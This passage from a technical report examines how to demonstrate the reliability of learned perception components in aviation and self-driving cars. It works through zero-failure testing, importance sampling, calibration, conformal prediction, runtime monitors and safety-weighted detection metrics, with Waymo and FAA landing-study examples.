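For aviation's strictest target, the test would do almost nothing to persuade an unconvinced assessor. If p is 10⁻⁹ per hour and ε is a tenth of that, a million failure-free hours would improve the odds in the system's favour by only 0.09%.

Most of these calculations also assume that tests are independent, but approaches flown in the same weather are not. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes this assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure immediately follows another.

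### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Running tests faster helps only some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could demonstrate the one-in-a-billion target in about 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight-control system that handles ten inputs a second would take more than a million years at the same testing speed.

Importance sampling saves time by making dangerous situations more common in a simulator than on the road and then correcting for the difference. If a situation x has probability f(x) on the road and g(x) in the simulator, each simulated failure in that situation counts as f(x)/g(x) failures.

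Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one mile in 100,000. The developers simulate 10,000 miles and put the pedestrian in half of them, and the car hits the pedestrian 50 times. Each collision has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimated rate is:

50 × 0.00002 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁷ collisions per mile

Ordinary simulated driving would take an average of ten million miles to produce one such collision.

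If pedestrians step out twice as often as assumed, the true collision rate is twice the estimate. The estimate also depends on how closely the simulated pedestrian and camera images resemble real ones. Finally, the developers have to know where the failures are, because importance sampling can measure a known danger precisely and still leave the rate of an unknown one almost unconstrained. The other 5,000 simulated miles had no pedestrian and no collisions, but by the zero-failure rule this only shows that ordinary driving causes fewer than 6 × 10⁻⁴ collisions per mile. That limit is 6,000 times the rate they calculated for the pedestrian.

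### Combining several versions

If two networks each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only about one time in a million. Developers could then support that figure with about 3,000 failure-free tests of each network, instead of three million failure-free tests of the pair.

Butler and Finelli show how much a system's estimated failure rate depends on whether its programs fail independently. In their example, three programs run once a second and vote on the result, and each program fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the system fails about 10⁻⁸ times an hour. If they may not be, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² times an hour. They also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. Far more versions failed on the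 same inputs than would be expected if the failures were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that versions can fail together even if their developers never share an idea, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of runway scenes are hard, and each network misses the obstacle in 10% of those and in none of the others. Each then fails on one scene in 1,000. Both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of scenes, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times more often than if their failures were independent. Networks trained on the same images probably have many of the same weaknesses. The general-purpose models that Kelly and colleagues tested, for example, often failed on the same questions.

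Developers cannot confirm that versions fail independently with a feasible test either. If each version fails 10⁻⁵ times an hour but versions fail together 10⁻⁷ times an hour, a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. A developer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

### Dividing the input space into cells

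Prior confidence in a network could also come from a systematic study of the network itself. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, developed a method partly for this purpose. It combines the operational profile with tests of how the network responds to small changes:

1. Divide all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. To choose the size, measure the distance between the closest examples with different labels.
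2. Estimate the share of actual use that falls in each cell. The method spreads each recorded example over its neighbourhood, so cells without examples can get a share too.
3. Run the network on random inputs from each cell and count the errors. Recorded examples supply the correct label. In a cell without examples, the network's own most common answer serves as the label. In a cell whose examples have different labels, every input counts as an error.
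4. Multiply each cell's error rate λᵢ by its share of use qᵢ and add the results, as for the landing camera's weather conditions. The total, λ, is the probability that the network misclassifies the next input.

Suppose an obstacle detector has only three cells. The figures after "±" are standard deviations, which describe how uncertain each share is.

| Cell | Share of use | Error rate in 1,000 random inputs | Contribution to λ |
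|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% ± 1 point | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 9% ± 1 point | 1% | 0.09% |
| C | 1% ± 0.5 points | 20% | 0.20% |
| **Total** | | | **0.38%** |

The method also calculates the uncertainty of the total. Each cell adds this amount to the variance, the square of the standard deviation:

λᵢ² × Var(qᵢ) + qᵢ² × Var(λᵢ) + Var(qᵢ) × Var(λᵢ)

Here the standard deviation of the total is about 0.14 percentage points, so the upper limit at 97.5% confidence is 0.38% + 1.96 × 0.14%, or about 0.65%. Slightly more than half of the variance comes from uncertainty about how often cell C occurs. Only better records of actual use would reduce that part, since running more inputs through the network cannot. The formula treats all the estimates as independent, but shares that add up to 100% cannot be strictly independent.

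Zhao and colleagues applied the method to three sets of points in a square and two sets of images:

| Data | Error on test data | Estimated error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Points, from a challenge set by Siemens | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 8.53% | 23.44% |

The estimates for points may be too low. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low values to robust networks, but they also assume that their data represent actual use. If they do, the test error estimates the same probability, and for the sparse points it is almost ten times higher. The labels in empty cells are a likely cause of the low estimates, because a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell gets a perfect score there.

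The published upper limits also look too low. For the Siemens points, the limit is 0.490%, barely above the estimate. The method's formula gives that limit only if the number listed as a variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the limit should be about 0.88%.

Images have too many cells to examine them all. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph were split into just two ranges, there would be about 10⁹²⁵ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore used another network to compress each photograph to 16 numbers, divided that smaller space into cells and tested the 23,000 cells that account for the most use. At 6.7 seconds per cell, this takes about 43 hours. They gave no upper limit for images. The high estimate for CIFAR-10 comes from altered copies of the photographs, and it applies in service only if a real camera produces similar alterations about as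 often as the method assumes.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues replaced the largest cells with a random sample of regions, weighted by use, so they could calculate upper limits for images. They also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle and a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered the estimated error for the underwater vehicle. For the robot, it cut the average precision of sign detection from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

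Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it remains difficult to learn the operational profile of images from sparse data, to label empty cells and to know how inputs vary within a cell. Until developers solve these problems, a random sample of real inputs gives a more direct estimate of the failure rate. The cell method is more useful for finding which regions contribute most to that rate.

### What Waymo's record can establish

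Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has the kind of mileage that Kalra and Paddock thought impractical for a test fleet. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. In its analysis, which runs to June 2026, the company found 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) gives the reduction as 82%.

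Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. If the human figure is exact and crashes occur independently, the true reduction is between about 79% and 84%, allowing for chance. The sample is clearly large enough for injury crashes, so it matters more whether the human drivers faced comparable roads and conditions. Human drivers would also look safer than they are unless the analysis corrects for missing reports. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that police reports miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes.

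An independent study found a smaller difference. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because one is for injury crashes and the other for crashes in general. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin, Texas, as an exception, so an average across cities is a poor guide to performance in any one of them.

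Even with no deaths, Waymo's 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million needed to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than the national rate for human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles. The comparison would still be rough, because the national figure includes roads and vehicles unlike Waymo's. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, it would need almost 24 more years to reach the estimated five billion miles needed to show a 20% improvement.

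The total also contains little information about unusual situations. Fortune reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 after several had entered a construction closure. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, so these incidents would not have appeared in its injury statistics even if they had happened before June.

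Suppose a car on a freeway meets a closure once every 100,000 miles and 5% of Waymo's miles were on freeways. The record would then include about 136 closures. Even if the cars had handled all of them correctly, the zero-failure rule would only put the failure rate below 2.2% per closure. The incidents also may not be independent, because cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same place. The cars could therefore have a serious weakness at freeway closures despite an 82% reduction in injury crashes.

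Software updates weaken the evidence further. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires the tested software to be the same version that the claim covers. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. Retraining a network can change its response to any input, including inputs that the old version handled correctly.

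If Waymo updated its software once a month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. At the current rate, a version would have about 11 injury crashes, compared with about 63 for human drivers over the same distance. That would be enough to show a reduction of at least 71% with 95% confidence. A month without deaths would only show that the death rate is below about 18 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 16 times the human average.

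Miles driven by older versions can support a claim about the new version if the developer has good reason to think the update did not make rare failures more common. This belief is a prior, so the developer again has to justify it. Developers can replay known dangers in simulation before the release, but the new version has not yet driven on roads, where unknown ones might appear.

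## Confidence scores and detection of unfamiliar inputs

Testing cannot reveal every rare danger before a system enters service, but a component that sometimes errs may still be acceptable if it signals when it is likely to be wrong, so that a fallback can take over. For example, if a camera-based landing system reports low confidence, the crew can ignore its guidance and land by eye. Such a warning could make a failure much less severe. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) classifies wrong guidance during a fully autonomous landing as a minor failure if a higher-level system detects it and a catastrophic one if nothing does.

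Developers can get a warning from the model's confidence score or from a detector that measures how much an input differs from the training data. Either could limit the damage if operating conditions no longer match the test conditions.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier usually calculates a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the outputs with 80% confidence are correct.

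The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the outputs into B bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin (conf) with the share of correct outputs (acc), and average the gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = (n₁/n) × |acc₁ − conf₁| + … + (n_B/n) × |acc_B − conf_B|

For an obstacle detector tested on 1,000 scenes, the calculation might look like this:

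| Confidence | Scenes | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 1.0 |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 90–100% | 700 | 97% | 95% | 2 points | 1.4 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | | | **3.4 points** |

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a bin. Suppose all 200 scenes in the middle bin have a confidence of 80% and half of them are foggy. If the detector is right on 95% of the clear scenes and 65% of the foggy ones, it is right on 80% overall, and the bin adds nothing to the ECE. In fog, however, the detector is wrong 35% of the time, while its confidence implies an error rate of 20%.

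The result also depends on where the testers draw the bins, and it is unreliable for small test sets. If they check the probabilities of all the classes, not only the highest probability, the number of bins becomes very large. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) reports that no accurate estimate is possible for a task with 1,000 classes.

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still not be useful. The obstacle classifier that answers "clear" to every image and is right 98% of the time has an ECE of zero if it always reports 98% confidence, but its confidence is the same whether or not an image contains an obstacle. Testers therefore often add the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, which also rewards a model for separating easy cases from hard ones.

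### How calibration changes with conditions

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a constant T before the classifier converts them into probabilities. With two classes and raw scores of 4 and 0, the confidence is 98%. Setting T = 2 lowers it to 88% without changing the chosen class. Developers choose the T that works best on held-back data, which usually come from the same source as the training data.

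*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), the first large comparison of such methods under distribution shift, tested them on photographs distorted in 16 ways at five strengths. The table gives each method's median ECE across the distorted test sets, in percentage points, and the level that the worst quarter of the sets reached or exceeded. "Dropout" averages the predictions from many runs of one network, with random units switched off in each run. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points.

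| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Calibration worsened under every method as distortion increased, and methods that were well calibrated on ordinary test data usually did not stay so on distorted data. On online advertisement click data, temperature scaling even raised the median error from 9.7 to 11.3 points. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit, but an aircraft would have to run all five on every image.

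The networks of 2019 were mostly overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer image classifiers are underconfident on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of ImageNet photographs but had an ECE of 9.4 points, mainly because its confidence was too low. Underconfidence can help when conditions change, because accuracy then tends to fall faster than confidence. A model with 86% accuracy and 77% confidence might drop to 70% accuracy and 68% confidence in fog, which would shrink the gap from nine points to two.

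Hekler and colleagues observed this effect on the replicated ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues had collected. On that set, the ECE of the newer models fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of the older models rose by 1.6 to 5.1. Recalibration removes the helpful underconfidence. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on familiar photographs to 1.6 points, but under the two strongest levels of distortion it raised the error of EVA, another new model, by 1.8 and 3.4 points compared with no correction.

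Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes of source, such as new scanners and hospitals. Adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary images, improved calibration after the change. It often worsened calibration on familiar data, and for ensembles it tended to worsen calibration after the change too. The best results came from fine-tuning large pretrained models, calibrating each one and then averaging them.

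The simple methods still fail under large shifts. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), one satellite-image model had an ECE of 40.0 points under cloud, and 40.3 after temperature scaling. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports calibration errors above 55 points for classifiers trained on photographs and tested on sketches, which a new method often cut to below 15. Even a 15-point error could mean that a model reporting 95% confidence is right only 80% of the time. An assessor should therefore ask for calibration results in each condition of the operational design domain, measured after any recalibration.

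### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a confidence score, with a guarantee of how often the set contains the right one. For the landing camera it could work as follows:

1. Keep 999 approaches out of training and take one image from each.
2. For each image, measure the largest distance between a reported corner and its true position.
3. Sort these errors and take the 950th smallest. Suppose it is six pixels.
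4. In flight, draw a circle with a radius of six pixels around each reported corner.

In general, with n calibration examples and an accepted miss rate of α, developers take the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new input to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Then:

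Pr(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

If we rank the new image's error together with the 999 calibration errors, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 950th smallest calibration error. This holds regardless of the network's quality, but a poor network gets larger circles.

The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new images. With one particular set of 999 approaches, the true coverage will usually be between about 93.6% and 96.3%. It is also an average over conditions. If 5% of images are foggy, the circles could contain all four corners in every clear image and in no foggy one:

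0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%

The guarantee would hold exactly, although the camera's stated precision would be wrong on every foggy approach.

A change in the mix of conditions breaks exchangeability. The mixes for the landing camera's two operators differ by a total variation distance of 30%, so a 95% guarantee for operator 1 falls to 65% for operator 2, even if images within each condition are alike for both operators.

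Developers can guarantee coverage for a specified group by calibrating on that group separately. For 95% coverage, each group needs at least 19 examples, because with fewer, k is larger than n and the set has to include every possible answer. With only 19, the radius is the largest error, and one calibration set in 20 will still give a true coverage below about 85%. For 99.9% coverage, each group needs at least 999 examples. If 5% of approaches are foggy, collecting 999 foggy ones takes about 20,000 random approaches.

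The number of calibration approaches needed grows in proportion to the number of groups. Ten conditions with five values each give 9,765,625 combinations, which would need about 186 million approaches at 19 per combination. Other methods handle overlapping groups, such as fog and night, by giving each image one threshold that depends on all the groups it belongs to. These methods need less data, but they cover only the listed groups, and the system must recognise in flight which groups apply. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 95% coverage for every individual image unless its prediction sets are too large to be useful.

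### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The score can be based on the input, such as its brightness or sharpness, or on the outputs, such as low confidence or disagreement within an ensemble. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking inside the network whether the features its output normally depends on are present. An image can look valid and produce a confident output even when those features are absent.

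Researchers usually report two figures. The first, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. The second is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that detects 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Many papers instead report the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones, so an assessor has to check which definition a paper uses.

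A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at any practical threshold. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 95% has to raise false alarms on about 25% of familiar images to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% would cut detection to 50%, and a system processing ten familiar images a second would still raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

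Both figures depend on which unfamiliar inputs the testers chose. Of the methods Ovadia and colleagues tested, temperature scaling made the CIFAR-10 network least certain about pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, but ensembles were better calibrated on distorted photographs. A developer who tested only with house numbers might have picked the wrong method for blurred or noisy photographs. Unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data are harder to detect. When classifiers trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria also received sequences from 60 other classes, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the sequences to which it gave at least 90% confidence.

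Published results also come from a narrow range of data. Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 papers on certifying learned systems and noted a lack of diversity in datasets and types of model. A detector's high score on unrelated photographs is weak evidence that it would flag a runway with worn markings as unfamiliar.

### The errors that a monitor misses

Unfamiliar inputs and misclassified inputs are different sets. Suppose that operator 1 flies 10,000 approaches, that 100 of them are unlike anything in the training data, and that the camera fails on 79 in all:

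| | Camera correct | Camera wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar approaches | 9,841 | 59 | 9,900 |
| Unfamiliar approaches | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Total** | **9,921** | **79** | **10,000** |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag all 100 unfamiliar approaches. It would stop 20 failures, reject 80 correct outputs and miss the other 59 failures. Many of the missed failures would occur on rainy nights, which are familiar but hard for the camera.

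What matters for the system is how often the monitor misses the component's actual errors:

rate of undetected failure = component's error rate × monitor's miss rate on those errors

If the developers had measured a miss rate of 5% on a benchmark of unfamiliar images and multiplied it by the camera's 0.79% error rate, they would have predicted an undetected failure rate of about 0.04%. The miss rate on the camera's real errors is 59 out of 79, or 75%, so the actual rate of undetected failures is 0.59%, about 15 times higher. The gap between predicted and actual rates can be just as large for confidence scores, because a misleading feature that causes an error may also make the network confident.

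Operator 1's camera fails about 4 × 10⁻³ times per flight hour. If every undetected failure were catastrophic, the strictest limit, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, would allow the monitor to miss only one failure in four million. To show this under the zero-failure rule, developers would have to test the monitor on 12 million failures without a miss. At 0.79 failures per 100 approaches, collecting that many would take about 1.5 billion approaches, the same number needed to test the camera and monitor together. For a major failure condition, 1,200 failures would be enough, from about 150,000 approaches. Developers can save time by creating errors artificially, but the miss rate they measure may then differ from the rate for real errors.

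### Checking the output against the runway's shape

A monitor is more likely to catch a network's errors if it uses information that the network lacks. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. They chose it because a network can be highly confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images. The check has four steps:

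1. The network reports the position of each runway corner, with a standard deviation for its likely error.
2. A program finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the reported corners, given the known size of the runway.
3. It calculates where the corners would appear from that position and compares them with the reported ones, in units of the standard deviations.
4. If the total squared discrepancy is too large, it rejects the output.

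The four runway corners supply eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation take six numbers to describe, so only two remain for checking. In one case, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. When Valentin and colleagues introduced an error of that size into all their validation cases, the check clearly separated the altered outputs from the originals.

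Valentin and colleagues did not test many other kinds of error, and they acknowledge that the check gets weaker as the errors at the corners become more correlated. If all four corners move in a way that matches a different aircraft position, the check finds no discrepancy. The check also needs accurate standard deviations. If they are too small, it raises false alarms, and if they are too large, it misses errors. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing their standard deviations by about 20% to improve calibration. This would divide the squared discrepancy by about 1.44, making the check less sensitive unless they also lowered the threshold.

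### The monitor in the FAA's landing-system study

The study by Balduzzi and colleagues was a joint project of the FAA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of neural networks for aviation. The FAA published it on 23 May 2022, according to AVweb (2022). In the system, one network finds the runway in the camera image and crops the image to the area around it. An ensemble of four other networks then estimates the runway's geometry from the cropped image, and conventional software turns the result into guidance.

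The monitor for the ensemble combines the uncertainty that each network predicts with the disagreement between the four, and rejects a crop if the total exceeds a threshold. For the test, the researchers used valid runway crops and crops in which the first network had mistaken something else for a runway during flight. They tried several thresholds, expressed here as a multiple of the score that 99% of the training images stayed below:

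| Threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| 0.66 (chosen) | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| 1.06 | 99.1% | 87.6% |

The recall of 96.4% must be the share of valid crops that the monitor accepted, not the share of bad crops it caught, because a higher threshold rejects fewer crops and recall rises with it. Precision is then the share of accepted crops that showed a runway. Neither figure is the miss rate, the share of false runways that the monitor let through, and calculating it from them requires the mix of crops in the test. The miss rate would have been about 1.4% with equal numbers of valid and false crops, and about 14% with ten valid crops for every false one. The researchers chose the threshold on the same images they used for the test, which makes the figures slightly better than they should be.

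The test covered only one kind of unfamiliar input. Balduzzi and colleagues list landing approaches outside the planned conditions and images with visual defects as other suitable cases, but report no results for them. They also did not measure how often the monitor fails to flag a wrong estimate for a real runway. This miss rate is required for the safety calculation.

On the validation data, the spread of the actual errors was about 51% to 73% of what the ensemble had predicted, so its uncertainty estimates were cautious on average. This comparison left out one runway where the errors were consistently biased, most likely because there was too little training data. An assessor would most want to know whether the monitor gives a warning on such a runway.

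For autonomous landing, the study assigns assurance level A to the monitoring function because losing it could lead to a crash. The ensemble's uncertainty score comes from neural networks, so using it as the monitor would move the problem of approving a learned component to the monitor.

The flight tests consisted of 18 approaches, flown before the function to warn of failures was in place. The system temporarily lost guidance on two approaches during the first flight. On the second flight, it gave slightly inaccurate guidance because the runway database contained incorrect data. The ensemble's uncertainty score could not have revealed that error, because the software uses the database's runway width only after the networks have run.

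## From a model's test score to the safety of the whole system

A test score usually counts a learned component's errors equally, whether they have no effect or lead to a collision. The argument for approval therefore depends on the metric counting the errors that cause harm. It also depends on the model in the vehicle behaving like the one developers tested, although the two are often not identical.

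### What a detector's score leaves out

An object detector for a car draws a box around each object it finds, with a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Testers count a box as correct if it has the right class and lies close enough to a real object. Then:

- precision = correct boxes / all boxes
- recall = real objects found / all real objects

A higher confidence threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision (AP) combines the results at every threshold. Suppose a test contains four cars, and the detector's five boxes, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1/1 when it finds the first car, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. It never finds the fourth, which counts as zero:

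AP = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 69%

Mean average precision (mAP), the standard score, is the average of AP over all classes. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) points out that common driving benchmarks give cars equal importance regardless of their distance from the vehicle. The table shows what mAP can hide in a test with 1,000 cars and 1,000 pedestrians.

| Objects | Number | Distance | Missed by detector A | Missed by detector B |
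|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant parked cars | 100 | 90 m | 100 | 0 |
| Other cars | 900 | 30 m | 0 | 0 |
| Nearby pedestrians | 100 | 10 m | 0 | 100 |
| Other pedestrians | 900 | 30 m | 0 | 0 |

If neither detector raises false alarms, each has an AP of 100% for one class and 90% for the other. Both therefore have an mAP of 95%, a recall of 95% and a precision of 100%. Detector A's misses would rarely matter, while detector B's could cause a vehicle to run somebody over.

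EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* also asks what 95% accuracy means and how the remaining 5% of errors are distributed. The aircraft-damage detector had a 95% target, and the other 5% could be the shallowest dents or every instance of one dangerous kind of damage. The target for air traffic speech was at most 10% of words wrong, so a transcript of a ten-word instruction can have one wrong word and still meet the target, even if that word is the runway number.

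### Weighting errors by danger

The simplest correction gives nearby objects more weight. Weighting each object in the table by 1/distance gives a total weight of 100/90 + 900/30 + 100/10 + 900/30, or 71.1. Detector A misses 1.1 of this and detector B misses 10, so their weighted recalls are 98% and 86%, although their unweighted recalls are equal.

However, distance is only a rough guide to danger. A vehicle travelling at 30 metres a second would reach a stationary car 60 metres ahead in two seconds, but that car gets a sixth of the weight of a pedestrian standing 10 metres away behind a barrier. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) therefore proposes an average precision that counts only visible objects that significantly affect the vehicle's planned movement. It separates safe errors from unsafe ones, such as missing a vehicle or placing it too far away.

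The proposal also compares the corners of boxes instead of their centres. If a detector is 10 degrees off on the angle of a 12-metre trailer, the centre can be right while one end is a metre out of place, perhaps in the car's lane. The same error moves the edge of a pedestrian's box by about five centimetres. A score that compares only centres misses both errors, and one that penalises the angle directly gives them the same penalty.

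A more general approach uses the planner, the software that chooses the car's path. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), testers run a planner on the true objects and again on the detected ones, then measure how much its predictions of the car's future positions differ. A missed object that would not have changed the plan adds nothing to the score. This metric ranked some sets of detections differently from existing metrics, and people without special training agreed with it significantly more often.

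Another method calculates how much a small change in another vehicle's predicted path changes the penalty score of the car's plan. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) illustrates it with two vehicles meeting head-on. A prediction that the other vehicle will swerve into the car's path has a sensitivity of 0.90, and a prediction that it will steer away has a sensitivity of 0.21. A metric that measures only the distance between predicted and actual positions cannot make this distinction.

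Faults in the planner also distort these metrics. A planner that gives too little weight to cyclists would make missed cyclists look harmless. The scores can also depend on luck, because a detector that misses a pedestrian while the car is already braking for a red light may get no penalty, although the same miss could kill somebody a minute later.

The best check on a detection metric is whether detectors that score better lead to better driving. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) put 16 detectors into a complete driving system in a simulator and measured its performance, including the number of collisions. The nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors such as those in position, orientation and velocity, predicted driving performance better than average precision did. This is surprising, because the nuScenes score does not take distance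 into account either. The study also advises against relying on planner-based metrics alone. A metric that looks closer to safety still needs testing against the behaviour of the whole vehicle.

### Errors that last from one image to the next

A car's detector processes many images a second, so a single miss may do no harm. At ten images a second, ten misses in a row leave the car without a detection for a second, in which it travels 14 metres at 50 kilometres an hour. If the detector misses an object in 5% of images, the probability that it misses the object in ten given images in a row depends on how the errors are related:

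- Independent errors: 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.
- Fully correlated errors: 5%, because a miss in the first image means a miss in all ten.
- A 90% chance that each miss is followed by another: 0.05 × 0.9⁹, or about 1.9%.

The usual test score is the same in all three cases. In practice, errors in successive images are likely to be correlated, because whatever hides a pedestrian in one image, such as glare or a dark coat, is usually still there a tenth of a second later.

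Balduzzi and colleagues measured this for the network that estimates the runway's geometry in the FAA's landing study. They calculated the correlation time, roughly how far apart in time two images must be for their errors to count as independent. Averaged over the real approaches in the training set, it was between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds for the five quantities they list. On one approach from the validation set, it ranged from 0.6 to 6.0 seconds. The system processed about six images a second, so with a correlation time of three seconds, 18 successive images contain about as much information as one independent image.

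The study's example of a statistical guarantee assumes a test on a million images, which the researchers estimate would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view to collect. At one independent image every three seconds, those hours supply only about 55,000 independent images, which weakens the guarantee by making its margins about four times wider.

Correlation between errors matters even more for the software that tracks the runway. This software fills short gaps by extrapolation and stops tracking after a set number of consecutive misses. For a detector that misses 10% of images, Balduzzi and colleagues estimate a 1.6% chance of losing the runway during five minutes if the tracker stops after five consecutive misses, and a chance of about 1.6 in ten million if it stops after ten. They assume independent errors "for simplicity" and state that a complete assessment would include correlations.

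Correlation between misses could greatly increase the risk of losing the runway. Suppose the detector still misses 10% of images, but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Misses then come in runs that average ten images, with a correlation time of about 2.8 seconds. Five minutes would contain about 18 runs, of which 39% would last at least ten images, so the tracker would lose the runway about seven times. This is only an illustration, because the study measured correlation times for the geometry network and not for the detector, but it shows that the figure of 1.6 in ten million means little without such a measurement.

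False detections can also persist across successive images. Random ones rarely line up well enough from one image to the next for the tracker to follow them, but a stretch of road that looks like a runway can cause a false detection in every image. Most of the false detections in the flight tests were persistent. Developers should therefore report the share of images with an error, along with either the lengths of runs of errors or the number of failures per approach or encounter.

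### From a failure budget to a requirement on the network

Safety engineers work in the opposite direction from testers, starting with the tolerable rate for a failure condition and dividing it among the possible causes, usually with a fault tree. A fault tree is a diagram with the failure condition at the top and the combinations of events that could produce it below. If any one of several events is enough to cause the failure condition, the engineers add the events' rates. If two events must happen together, the engineers multiply the rate of one by the probability of the other, provided the events are independent.

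For the landing camera, suppose that wrong guidance without a warning is a major failure condition, which the FAA tolerates about 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour. The engineers could derive a requirement as follows:

1. Allow 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for errors by the network, 3 × 10⁻⁶ for errors in the runway database and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for everything else.
2. Assume that a monitor misses 1% of the network's failures. The network may then fail 4 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour.
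3. With one approach in each two-hour flight, this allows 8 × 10⁻⁴ failures per approach, or 0.08 per 100.

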